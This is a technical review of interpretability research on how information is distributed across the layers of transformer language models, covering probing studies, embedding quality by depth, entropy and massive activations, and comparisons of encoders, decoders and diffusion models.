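Ethayarajh also reports that a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in any layer. He defines this share using the first principal component, the direction that accounts for more of the vectors' squared length than any other. For vectors of equal length, the share can't be lower than their average cosine similarity. *Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) reports an average similarity of 0.47 even between random words in BERT's last layer, so the 5% figure doesn't fit Ethayarajh's definition.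 Subtracting each word's average vector first could produce such a low figure, but it would also remove most of what a fixed vector captures. The result is therefore poor evidence that fixed vectors would be a bad substitute for contextual ones.

Wang and Zhang used seven models to compare only occurrences of a word in the same sense. Similarity was fairly high in the bottom layers, lower in the middle and higher again towards the top. The rise seems to conflict with the steady decline Ethayarajh found, but Wang and Zhang did not correct their layer curves for anisotropy, which tends to increase in the upper layers. In GPT-2's last layer, for example, the similarity was 0.99 for same-sense occurrences and 0.97 for random words.

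They also found that the first words of different sentences have unusually similar vectors in most of the models. This similarity can hide a difference in word sense. When both target words opened their sentences, BERT's last layer scored only 53.5% on Word-in-Context, and putting quotation marks around the sentences raised the score to 61.9%.

### Facts given in the prompt

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, tested at which layer a fact from the prompt becomes detectable in the tokens of a later question. For each of 50 facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages supporting the truth and 100 supporting a false alternative. For example, some passages described Mike Flanagan as a film director and others as a graphic designer. Llama 2 then received one passage followed by the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" A linear probe was used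 to predict which kind of passage came first from the representation of a token in the question. Because the question was always the same, this representation could differ only through attention to the passage.

Ju and colleagues scored the probes by $\mathcal V$-usable information, where $\mathcal V$ is the family of probes allowed, here linear ones:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_\ell \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_\ell)$$

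The first term is the average number of bits needed to encode a label with the best probe that has no access to the hidden state. The second is the same average for the best probe that has access to it. With two equally common labels, the first term is 1 bit. If a probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the second term is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, and the information is 0.85 bits. Unlike accuracy, this score can distinguish between two layers whose probes make no errors. It can also be negative on test data if a probe does worse than guessing.

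The information at the question's last token generally increased with depth, but it declined in the last few layers of the 70B model. In the lower layers, tokens naming the subject and the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", held more of the information than other tokens did. In later layers, this difference disappeared and then reversed. Ju and colleagues suggest that attention passes the information to tokens such as "Answer" and the colon, where the model prepares its reply.

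The comparison partly reflects word order. "What" comes before "Mike Flanagan", so the causal mask means its hidden state can't contain information about which fact the question asks for, while the tokens of "Answer:" can attend to the whole question. A probe could also succeed by detecting whether the passage was about film or design, even if the hidden state didn't represent the fact itself.

A second experiment reduced the problem of topic by using passages that gave one of four made-up passwords for a president's laptop. The maximum score was therefore about 2 bits. Ju and colleagues also inserted irrelevant passages after the one with the password. At the last token of the question, Llama 2 70B had the following average scores in bits:

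| Layers | No irrelevant passages | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.11 | −0.44 |
| 40–44 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 45–49 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Ju and colleagues describe the loss in the middle layers as forgetting. A delay seems more likely, because the scores nearly recovered by layers 45 to 49 and the model still answered almost every question correctly. The password remains available at earlier tokens, and the last token may take it in later when more text comes in between. Bogdan's filler experiment showed a similar shift. Both studies are correlational, so neither establishes when the model uses the information.

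*LLM-Microscope* (2025) also argues that tokens with little meaning of their own carry context. Removing common function words and punctuation from the input hurt performance on tests of knowledge and of handling long texts. The model therefore needs something in those tokens, but the drop may not come from lost context, because deleting them also makes the text less grammatical and can change its meaning. The experiment also doesn't show at which layer the tokens take in context.

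### When does a token stop needing the others?

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this by changing the hidden states of all tokens before the current one. They used three general decoders with 32 layers each (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B), plus Llemma 7B for arithmetic. Above a chosen layer, they either froze these hidden states or skipped attention altogether. In other runs, they replaced the hidden states with random vectors at a single layer.

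Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that when a model had to name a country's capital, freezing the vectors throughout the top half of the model made little difference, and using random vectors in the top 30% did little harm. They also replaced the vector for "Italy" with one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The swap changed the answer from Rome to Paris when made below a certain layer, but had no effect in the top third. They conclude that the model first gathers information from other tokens and then processes it within the current token.

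Freezing the earlier tokens' vectors shows only that those tokens need no further processing, because the current token can still attend to the frozen vectors. Replacing the vectors with random ones, or skipping attention, tests whether the current token still needs information from the earlier tokens at all.

The cut-off also varied by task. When the answer had to be a passage from a given text, Mistral matched its normal score only if freezing began at layer 30. On arithmetic, freezing from layer 16 onward did not reduce accuracy, but random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers. Skipping attention reduced arithmetic accuracy to chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that arithmetic may need attention throughout the model because every token matters.

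In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found otherwise for sums of three numbers in Llama 3 8B. They replaced each token's vector after the first 15 blocks with its average over many other problems containing the same token in the same position. This kept general information about the number and the type of problem but removed information about the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to all the others in the 16th and 17th blocks only, and after that only to itself and the marker that opens the text. This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

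That marker may explain part of the disagreement. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to it severely harmed performance, even though it carries no information about the sum. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's harsher tests either remove access to the marker, by skipping attention, or destroy its contents, by replacing all earlier vectors with random ones. Freezing leaves it intact. The harsher tests may therefore have damaged something other than the flow of numbers. But the brief transfer was not enough for every operation. The same restricted model kept only 71.0% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers on multiplication and 31.2% on problems of the form $A-B+C$.

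Other experiments on Llama models suggest that the last token's role grows with depth. *KVComm* (2025) removed or kept individual tokens' hidden states and found that the last token's mattered most in the later layers. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) uses this idea to save computation. From a chosen layer upwards, one of its methods limits attention to a sliding window, and another stops updating earlier tokens.

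Results from a copying task are a reason for caution about such cut-offs. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts containing a name and asked for that name. When the model could attend to the name only within a window of 8 to 12 layers, it often succeeded if the window was in the second half of its 36 layers, but never if it was in the first half. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time caused few or no failures in the first half and many in the second, especially just past the middle and near the end.

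The capital and copying tasks may differ because naming a capital takes more processing after the information arrives. The model has to take in the country early enough to recall its capital, while a name that only needs copying can arrive much later. If so, the depth at which attention is no longer needed depends on how much processing remains.

Early attention still matters in the copying task, but at other tokens. When He et al. stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model often gave another form of it, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five prompts, it often gave the wrong name or none. Restoring that attention in layers 5 and 6 alone substantially improved exact copying in both prompts.

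## Which layer gives the best representation of a whole text?

An intermediate layer usually represents a whole text better than the last layer does. Some researchers find the best layer in the middle of the model, and others find it only a few layers below the top.

### Every layer on 32 tasks

Skean and colleagues used each layer's output as a text embedding and scored it on 32 MTEB tasks. There were ten classification tasks, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking (sorting a short list of candidates by relevance) and three on classifying pairs of texts. The models included two families of decoders (Pythia and Llama 3), the encoder BERT and the state-space model Mamba. They also tested LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 that attends in both directions and was trained further to produce embeddings.

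In all these architectures, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gain over the last layer ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates such gains, but it is unlikely to explain the larger ones. In slides for a 2025 talk, Skean and colleagues advise testing the layers between 20% and 70% of a model's depth.

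The gain is lower in small encoders. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly encoders and all with at most 581 million parameters, on 13 datasets. Across 383 evaluations of encoders, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average, and the last layer was the best in 23.5% of them.

### Entropy as a measure of compression

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured how compressed each layer is. For a text of $N$ tokens, they stack one layer's hidden states as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute $K = ZZ^\top$. The entry of $K$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of tokens $i$ and $j$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ show how the total squared length of the vectors divides among perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives shares $p_i$, and the matrix-based entropy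 is

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The second formula is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which Skean and colleagues mostly use. Entropy is high when the vectors spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. A text of two tokens has two eigenvalues:

| The two token vectors | Shares $p_1$, $p_2$ | Entropy $S_1$ |
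|---|---|---|
| Equal length, at right angles | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Equal length, same direction | 1, 0 | 0 bits |
| At right angles, one ten times as long | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

In the third case, the two token vectors differ in direction as much as in the first. The entropy is close to zero only because one vector is much longer than the other.

Prompt entropy applies this formula to the tokens of a single text. Dataset entropy applies it to many texts, each represented by the average of its token vectors.

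### The compression valley

In Pythia 410M, prompt entropy falls steeply in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Skean and colleagues call this a compression valley. Larger Pythia models had deeper valleys, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The valley also deepened during training, while the earliest layers settled quickly. BERT's entropy stayed high at every layer, and Mamba's curve was much flatter than Pythia's.

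Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to next-token training, which they think pushes a model to discard detail in its middle layers. They support this with results from five image models that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. AIM, which learns to predict the next patch, had an entropy valley, and its intermediate layers classified images best. The other four (ViT, BEiT, MAE and DINOv2) learn from labels, from reconstructing hidden patches or from matching altered copies of an image, and their classification accuracy rose all the way to the final layers.

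The comparison suggests that the pattern isn't specific to language. But only one of the image models predicts the next patch, and it differs from the others in more than its training task. Mamba learns to predict the next token but has no deep valley, so next-token training alone can't explain the valley. BERT has no valley either, yet its intermediate layers outperform its last one. A simpler explanation for the weak last layer, which would cover all three models, is that the top layers specialise in the prediction task. Voita and colleagues found this specialisation when they varied only that task.

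In Pythia 410M, layers with lower entropy tended to score higher on the MTEB tasks. This is weak evidence that compression helps. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so entropy and score both change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves over 24 layers can correlate strongly for unrelated reasons. Further training of Llama 3 also produced one LLM2Vec model with higher entropy than the original and another with lower entropy, although both became better at giving a text and a misspelt copy similar vectors.

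Skean and colleagues also offer theorems that link entropy to other measures of quality, but two of them do not hold as stated. In the first, effective rank, which estimates how many directions the vectors use from the square roots of the eigenvalues, can't exceed $e^{S_1}$, with $S_1$ in natural logarithms. This inequality is backwards, since the last row of the table above has an effective rank of 1.36 and an $e^{S_1}$ of 1.06. In the second, dataset entropy is higher when the tokens within each text are more spread out. The proof omits the division by the sum of the eigenvalues, and with that division, the two cases it compares have the same dataset entropy.

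### One very long vector

The valley in decoders comes mostly from a single token, the marker that opens the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked this marker through six models. In most of them, the length of its vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. Researchers call the extreme values in such a vector massive activations. At the same depth, entropy fell sharply and the marker became an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads put most of their weight on it even though it has no content of its own.

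*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which studied mainly Llama and Qwen models, reports that these activations are confined to the intermediate layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long vector must lower the entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first vector's direction. That direction then accounts for $M + \alpha R$ of the total $M + R$. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction that accounts for the most, so its share is at least as large:

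$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

Suppose a text has 20 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then $M/R = 10{,}000/19 \approx 526$. Even if all the other vectors are at right angles to the first, $p_1$ is at least 0.998 and the entropy is at most 0.03 bits. Twenty vectors of equal length at right angles to one another would have an entropy of 4.3 bits.

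The researchers confirmed the cause by removing what the first block's feed-forward network adds to the start marker in Llama 3 8B. Entropy in the middle layers then stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in several stages, and the entropy valley disappeared only when the researchers blocked every stage. The link to attention sinks is less consistent, because in some models the sinks remained after the valley had gone.

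The result also explains two of Skean and colleagues' observations. They found that entropy drops sharply only after a block's output joins the residual stream, while the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network are only mildly compressed, as expected if the long vector stays in the residual stream from layer to layer. They also found that Mamba's curve is flat, possibly because Mamba has no attention and so doesn't need an attention sink.

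Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless argue that compression makes the middle layers good for embeddings, because it discards irrelevant information. They repeated the 32 MTEB tasks on larger decoders, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. But their compressed phase runs from 20% to 85% of depth, so a peak near the middle would fall inside it, and in Llama 3 8B almost every layer has the long vector. They measured the intervention's effect on entropy and attention, not on embedding scores, so it doesn't show that removing the compression would make the embeddings worse. The entropy of a layer with such a vector is also a poor measure of variation among the other tokens, which may be as varied as before.

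Their experiments do show how much the best depth depends on the use. On ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first applied the model's own unembedding matrix to each layer to predict the answer as the next token. In the larger models, accuracy stayed nearly flat until about half the depth and then rose up to the last layer. A linear classifier trained on the same questions did best at 25% to 75% of depth. A classifier can therefore extract a usable answer from much earlier layers than the unembedding matrix can.

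### High dimension at the same depth

A different measure of geometry seems to contradict the valley. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it.

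The estimate uses distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

Reaching twice as many neighbours means going 1.41 times as far on a flat sheet, but only 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues fitted a statistical version of this relationship to the last-token vectors of 20-word passages, using 50,000 passages from each of three text collections.

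They tested five decoders with 32 layers each, among them Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, although each vector has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, it started to rise around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lay between layers 17 and 23. Shuffling the words removed the peak, and untrained models had none, so it probably reflects something the models learn about language.

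The middle layers of Llama 3 8B are both compressed and high-dimensional because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, where the start marker's enormous vector dominates. Cheng and colleagues measured dimensionality across the last tokens of many texts, which never include the start marker. The marker's vector can therefore be enormous in a layer where the last-token vectors still differ from text to text in many ways.

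Cheng and colleagues then ran five of the tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT. Accuracy on sentence length fell sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy on the three tasks that require syntax or meaning, such as detecting an out-of-place word, reached roughly its highest level within the peak and then stayed there. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments levelled off at the same depth. The peak therefore indicates the first layers that work well for these tasks, but it doesn't identify a best layer, since later layers did about equally well.

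An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues instead found the best semantic information in low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this conflict is partly due to different methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors and classified texts by their nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues trained a probe on the last token's vector. A trained probe can ignore directions that would distort the distances used to find nearest neighbours.

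### A study that finds the middle weak

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, by Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, finds the weakest text representations in the layers where Skean and colleagues expect the strongest. The study covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B.

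Its first test checks whether a layer responds to meaning or only to shared words. Each item consists of a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reuses most of the sentence's words:

| Sentence | Paraphrase | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| A caption about a motorcycle parked in a building | The same fact, with the building mentioned first | The original wording, with "outside" in place of "inside" |
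| The start of a statement about where Justin Fleming came from | The same, with "native to" in place of "originally from" | Nearly the original wording, but about Andrew Durante |

A layer passes an item if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Any of the three pairs could be the closest, so a layer with random vectors would pass a third of the time. The test used 4,752 items based on image captions, like the first row, and 125,000 about facts, like the second.

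With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. With the last token's vector, it mostly stayed flat through the middle layers and improved only in the later ones. Instruction tuning made little difference in the lower half of the models but helped in the upper half. The two embedding models were nearly perfect on the factual items, where the distractor names a different person or place. They still performed poorly on captions in which only a relation or an attribute changed, such as "inside" to "outside" or "open" to "closed".

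The second test measured how easily a linear probe can recover a token's identity from its hidden state. Recovery was best in the first layers and worst around the middle, then partly improved before falling again near the output. The middle layers also confused sentences with their distractors most often, so poor recovery of exact words does not necessarily mean that a layer represents meaning better. Sentences with similar words can still get similar vectors even when the exact words are hard to recover.

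In the third test, the researchers scored each layer on MTEB tasks. Scores for classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose through the early layers, dipped around the middle and recovered towards the top. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth. Clustering scores generally rose, though unevenly. The embedding models' scores rose slowly or not at all through the middle layers, then rose sharply. Most models scored best in one of their last few layers, though not always the last.

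The researchers place the weak region at about 40% to 60% of depth, where prompt entropy is at its lowest and starts to recover. They conclude that good text representations form while the vectors spread out again. However, one of their own models, KaLM, makes a direct link to entropy doubtful. It attends to the whole input and its entropy stays roughly constant with depth, yet its middle layers are also weak. In Skean and colleagues' study, BERT had good intermediate layers without a dip in entropy. Low entropy therefore seems unnecessary for either a good layer or a bad one. When Batra and colleagues used entropy to choose layers for encoders, the chosen layers scored 0.29 points below the last layer on average.

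The researchers also trained a probe on word senses in Gemma 3 12B. Its accuracy dipped in the middle layers too, but was no higher in the later layers than in the early ones. So the best layer for a whole text can be near the top of a decoder even when the best layers for a single word are lower.

### Why the results differ

Both sides agree that the last layer is often not the best. Skean et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. find that layers around mid-depth perform well, but Rizwan et al. find that they perform poorly. No model appears on both sides, so differences between the models could explain the disagreement. Model size and age are unlikely explanations, because Queipo-de-Llano et al. found a middle peak in Llama 3 8B, which is from the same family as the Llama 3.2 3B model that Rizwan et al. tested, and is larger.

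The choice of tasks probably explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks include all three classification tasks and three of the four similarity tasks from Rizwan and colleagues' lexicality study, where scores on both types dipped in the middle layers. Averaging over the 32 tasks is also unlikely to hide such a dip. Reranking and clustering could mask it if they have no dip themselves, but they make up only 10 of the tasks, and the other 22 belong to types for which Rizwan and colleagues found one.

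Retrieval is the main type of task that Skean and colleagues left out, and it may favour higher layers. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) built text embeddings for Llama 2 by pooling the value vectors that its attention heads compute. Using all the layers instead of only the lower half raised the average score from 22.0 to 38.3 on three retrieval tasks, but only from 62.2 to 65.6 on three similarity tasks. The upper half of the model therefore contributed much more to retrieval than to similarity, so a benchmark without retrieval could make the upper layers look less useful than they are. However, value vectors aren't hidden states, and the comparison doesn't identify a best layer.

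The pooling method can also greatly change which layer is best. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, the best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs when the tokens were averaged, and a late one in 66.8% when the special start token was used. This is probably because the start token first has to collect information from the words, as seen in Jawahar and colleagues' tests of BERT. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), which compares 31 models, uses each model's recommended pooling method where there is one.

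A prompt can make a decoder summarize a text in its last token. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested two such prompting methods on sentence similarity in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The second-to-last layer was best or very close to it, and the last layer was always worse. This fits the word-sense results of Liu and colleagues, where a prompt asking for a word's meaning also made a later layer the best.

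Pooling alone can't explain the disagreement, because Rizwan and colleagues found better pass rates in the later layers both with averaged vectors and with the last token. But it may account for some of the dip, which was clearer with averaging. If their average over all token positions includes the start marker, the marker's long vector dominates the average in the layers where they found the dip. Suppose the marker's vector has length 100 and the vectors of a text's remaining tokens add up to a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Two texts whose remaining vectors are identical have a cosine similarity of 1, and two whose remaining vectors are unrelated still have 0.99. The similarities can keep the same order, but that order then depends partly on how many tokens each text has. This would favour the distractor, which usually has about as many tokens as the original sentence, over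 a paraphrase of a different length.

Whether the problem arises can depend on whether the tokenizer adds the start marker. In Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations only when the input began with the marker. Gemma 3 models had massive activations with or without the marker, but they were much weaker without it.

The marker can't explain the whole dip, because the token-identity and word-sense probes, which read the vectors of individual words, also lost accuracy in the middle layers. Averaging in the marker would lower the middle-layer scores in any other study too, so it could explain the disagreement only if the studies treated the marker differently. Running the same decoder on the same tasks, with and without the marker in the average, would test this.

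## How much do architecture and training change the answer?

Training can shift the best layer for a property by several places, even between models of the same depth and similar design. Some patterns hold across architectures. For example, Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers have an advantage over the last one, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found that word features keep the same order. Models differ more in where information peaks and how much of it remains accessible at the top. The causes are hard to separate because most comparisons are between models that differ in several ways at once.

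### Three encoders with twelve layers each

The clearest early comparison came in 2021, when Fayyaz and colleagues probed the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. The three models learn from different tasks:

- BERT restores masked words.
- XLNet predicts the words of a text in a random order, so a prediction can draw on words from both sides.
- ELECTRA looks for replaced words. A second network fills masked positions with plausible guesses, and ELECTRA decides for every word whether it is the original.

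Fayyaz and colleagues scored each layer separately by compression, where higher is better. The table gives the best layer for each task and, in brackets, the share of its compression that remains at layer 12:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 (73%) | 6 (51%) | 8 (84%) |
| Entities | 9 (93%) | 4 (70%) | 6 (84%) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (82%) | 4 (63%) | 7 (86%) |
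| Coreference | 9 (89%) | 9 (71%) | 10 (81%) |
| Relations | 9 (85%) | 10 (78%) | 8 (76%) |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet holds linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in later ones. The evidence for XLNet is good. XLNet peaks two to five layers before BERT on three tasks, and on the other two its curve is almost flat from about the middle up to layer 9 or 10. The evidence for ELECTRA is weaker because the model peaks later than BERT only on coreference. On entities, both its peak and its centre of gravity are earlier than BERT's.

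Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the training task determines where the information ends up. In their view, the top layers of BERT and XLNet can lose information about context because those layers have to recover words, which is a surface task. ELECTRA has to judge whether each word fits its context, so it needs that information in later layers. This could account for the difference between XLNet and ELECTRA, but BERT and XLNet both recover words and still have very different profiles. BERT also keeps a larger share of its peak than ELECTRA on three of the five tasks. XLNet differs from BERT in architecture as well as training task, which might explain part of the gap.

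Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on MNLI, a dataset for textual entailment, and probed them again. The upper layers lost linguistic information, most of all in XLNet. On dependencies, compression at layer 12 fell from 7.3 to 3.1 in XLNet, from 11.1 to 9.8 in BERT and from 13.6 to 12.0 in ELECTRA. Not every layer lost information, and XLNet's best score on entities rose from 15.5 to 15.9.

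XLNet's upper layers also improved the most on MNLI itself. They did no better than BERT's before fine-tuning but outperformed them afterwards, so a layer profile measured on the pretrained XLNet is a poor guide to its upper layers after fine-tuning. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that these layers were freer to change because they held less specific information to begin with.

### Turning points in 31 models

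A much larger comparison, *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026), looks at how vectors change from layer to layer instead of probing for particular properties. It uses the texts of 30 MTEB tasks and covers 31 models, of which 25 are embedding models (13 built on encoders and 12 on decoders) and 6 are base models.

At each layer, they pooled every text into one vector and found the directions in which the texts vary most. These directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. The angles between the subspaces of two layers give a distance between those layers. Curvature then measures how sharply the path bends at a layer. The researchers take the triangle formed by three consecutive layers, with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ and area $A$, and compute

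$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{abc}$$

If the three layers lie on a straight line, the area and curvature are both zero. If the two steps each have length 1 and meet at a right angle, the third side is $\sqrt 2$, the area is 0.5 and the curvature is 1.41.

Neighbour retention measures whether the same texts stay close together. For each of up to 500 texts $i$, the researchers find the 20 nearest texts at layer $\ell$ and again at layer $\ell+1$. If $N_\ell(i)$ is the first set, the retention is

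$$J_\ell(i) = \frac{|N_\ell(i)\cap N_{\ell+1}(i)|}{|N_\ell(i)\cup N_{\ell+1}(i)|}$$

If 15 of the 20 neighbours stay the same, the two sets contain 25 different texts between them, so the retention is 15/25, or 0.6. The last column below gives the average retention in the last third of the layers minus the average in the first third:

| Type of model | Average depth of the curvature peak | Range | Late minus early retention |
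|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedding models | 0.56 | 0.08–0.99 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedding models | 0.89 | 0.87–0.95 | +0.144 |
| Base models | 0.78 | 0.38–0.92 | +0.121 |

In decoders, the neighbourhoods settle towards the top layers, where the curvature also peaks. The encoders' peaks vary very widely. Their average relative depth is 0.56, and Jiang, Yang and Tam describe the encoders as peaking at mid-depth, but only four of the 13 models peak between 0.4 and 0.7.

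The embedding models E5-large-v2 and Snowflake-Arctic-Embed-L both build on BERT-large, yet the first peaks at 0.08 and the second at 0.99. Their further training must account for this gap, since they share a design and a depth. Model size matters less here. In three families, the versions built on BERT-base and BERT-large peak at 0.11 and 0.08 (E5), 0.77 and 0.84 (BGE), and 0.50 and 0.67 (GTE).

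The decoder embedding models agree much more closely, but eight of the 12 build on the same base model, Mistral 7B. All eight peak at 0.87, almost the same place as Mistral 7B (0.86). The lower average for base models comes mostly from GPT-2, which peaks at 0.38; the other five average 0.86. The table is therefore better evidence that recent decoders peak late than that decoder embedding models differ from base models.

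Curvature depends on the length of the steps as well as the angle between them, so a curvature peak does not necessarily mark a change in what the model is doing. Making every step ten times as long divides the curvature by ten. GPT-2 has a mean curvature of 0.81 and a mean step length of 2.2, while Llama 3.2 1B has a mean curvature of 0.11 and a mean step length of 14.5. Multiplying the two cancels the scale and gives 1.8 for GPT-2 and 1.6 for Llama, so the sevenfold difference in curvature comes almost entirely from step length. A late peak in a decoder may mark layers where the subspace moves little, which would fit the high neighbour retention there. Neither measure identifies the layer with the best text representation.

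### Diffusion models and the weights they start from

Researchers can use diffusion language models to test whether a model's training task or its starting weights shape its layers. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of similar size. Qwen2.5 7B is an ordinary decoder trained on next-token prediction. LLaDA 8B was trained from scratch to fill in masked text. Dream 7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model.

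One study measured the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states at neighbouring layers. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers, so each of those layers changed the vectors little. It then declined and was lowest in the last eight layers. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had such a plateau, and Dream's curve closely followed Qwen2.5's.

Consecutive tokens also had very similar vectors in the first half of LLaDA, while in Qwen2.5 and Dream the vectors changed substantially from one token to the next at every depth. Goel and colleagues interpret this similarity in LLaDA as a sign that its early layers represent the whole text more than the latest word. Cosine similarity alone is weak evidence for that, because a few dimensions with very large values could produce the same pattern.

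To check whether the similar layers were redundant, Goel and colleagues skipped those with the highest similarity, never two in a row. After skipping four layers, the models kept the following percentages of their normal scores on two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

| Test | LLaDA Instruct | Dream base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94 | 68 | 18 | 42 |
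| MATH-500 | 87 | 50 | 31 | 37 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 61 | 29 | 45 |
| MBPP | 100 | 80 | 37 | 47 |

LLaDA is clearly the most tolerant of skipped layers. The way it generates text can't be the whole reason, because Dream also generates by diffusion. But LLaDA still needs its early layers as a group. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and a dozen rotations of that size can add up to a large change in a vector's direction. When Goel and colleagues skipped eight layers and allowed consecutive ones, LLaDA's retention on GSM8K fell from 94% to 40%.

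Goel and colleagues also suggest that diffusion training gave Dream some of the redundancy seen in LLaDA, since the base version of Dream tolerated four missing layers better than Qwen2.5 did. But that comparison is between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. When both models were instruction-tuned, Dream did worse than Qwen2.5 on all four tests.

Dream's similarity curve suggests that a model can retain the similarity profile of its starting weights after its training task changes. A simple explanation is that Dream had relatively little diffusion training. According to *MDPO* (2025), this training used 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Longer diffusion training might have erased the inherited profile.

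A model can also change how it performs particular tasks while its profile stays stable. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced which connections between components are needed for specific tasks in Qwen2.5 and Dream, and in Llama 2 and a diffusion model made from it. The components stayed largely the same, but on some tasks the important connections moved to a different depth. For the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, the paper found no such move into the early layers. Changing the number of denoising steps did not account for the moves.

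The evidence for an effect of the diffusion objective itself rests on one model, LLaDA. Goel and colleagues knew of no other diffusion model trained from scratch that was large enough for comparison. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 come from different developers and differ in much besides the objective, so the early plateau could have another cause. Testing a second large diffusion model trained from scratch would show whether the plateau is typical. Training Dream from random weights would also show how much its results depend on starting from Qwen2.5.

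### Late layers in four instruction-tuned models

Decoders with the same general design can differ in their late layers. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognise which of 16 categories a prompt belonged to. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became recognisable earlier than others. In Mistral 7B, accuracy dropped in the late layers. The 8B Llama model stood out because the probes' confidence was strongly concentrated in those layers.

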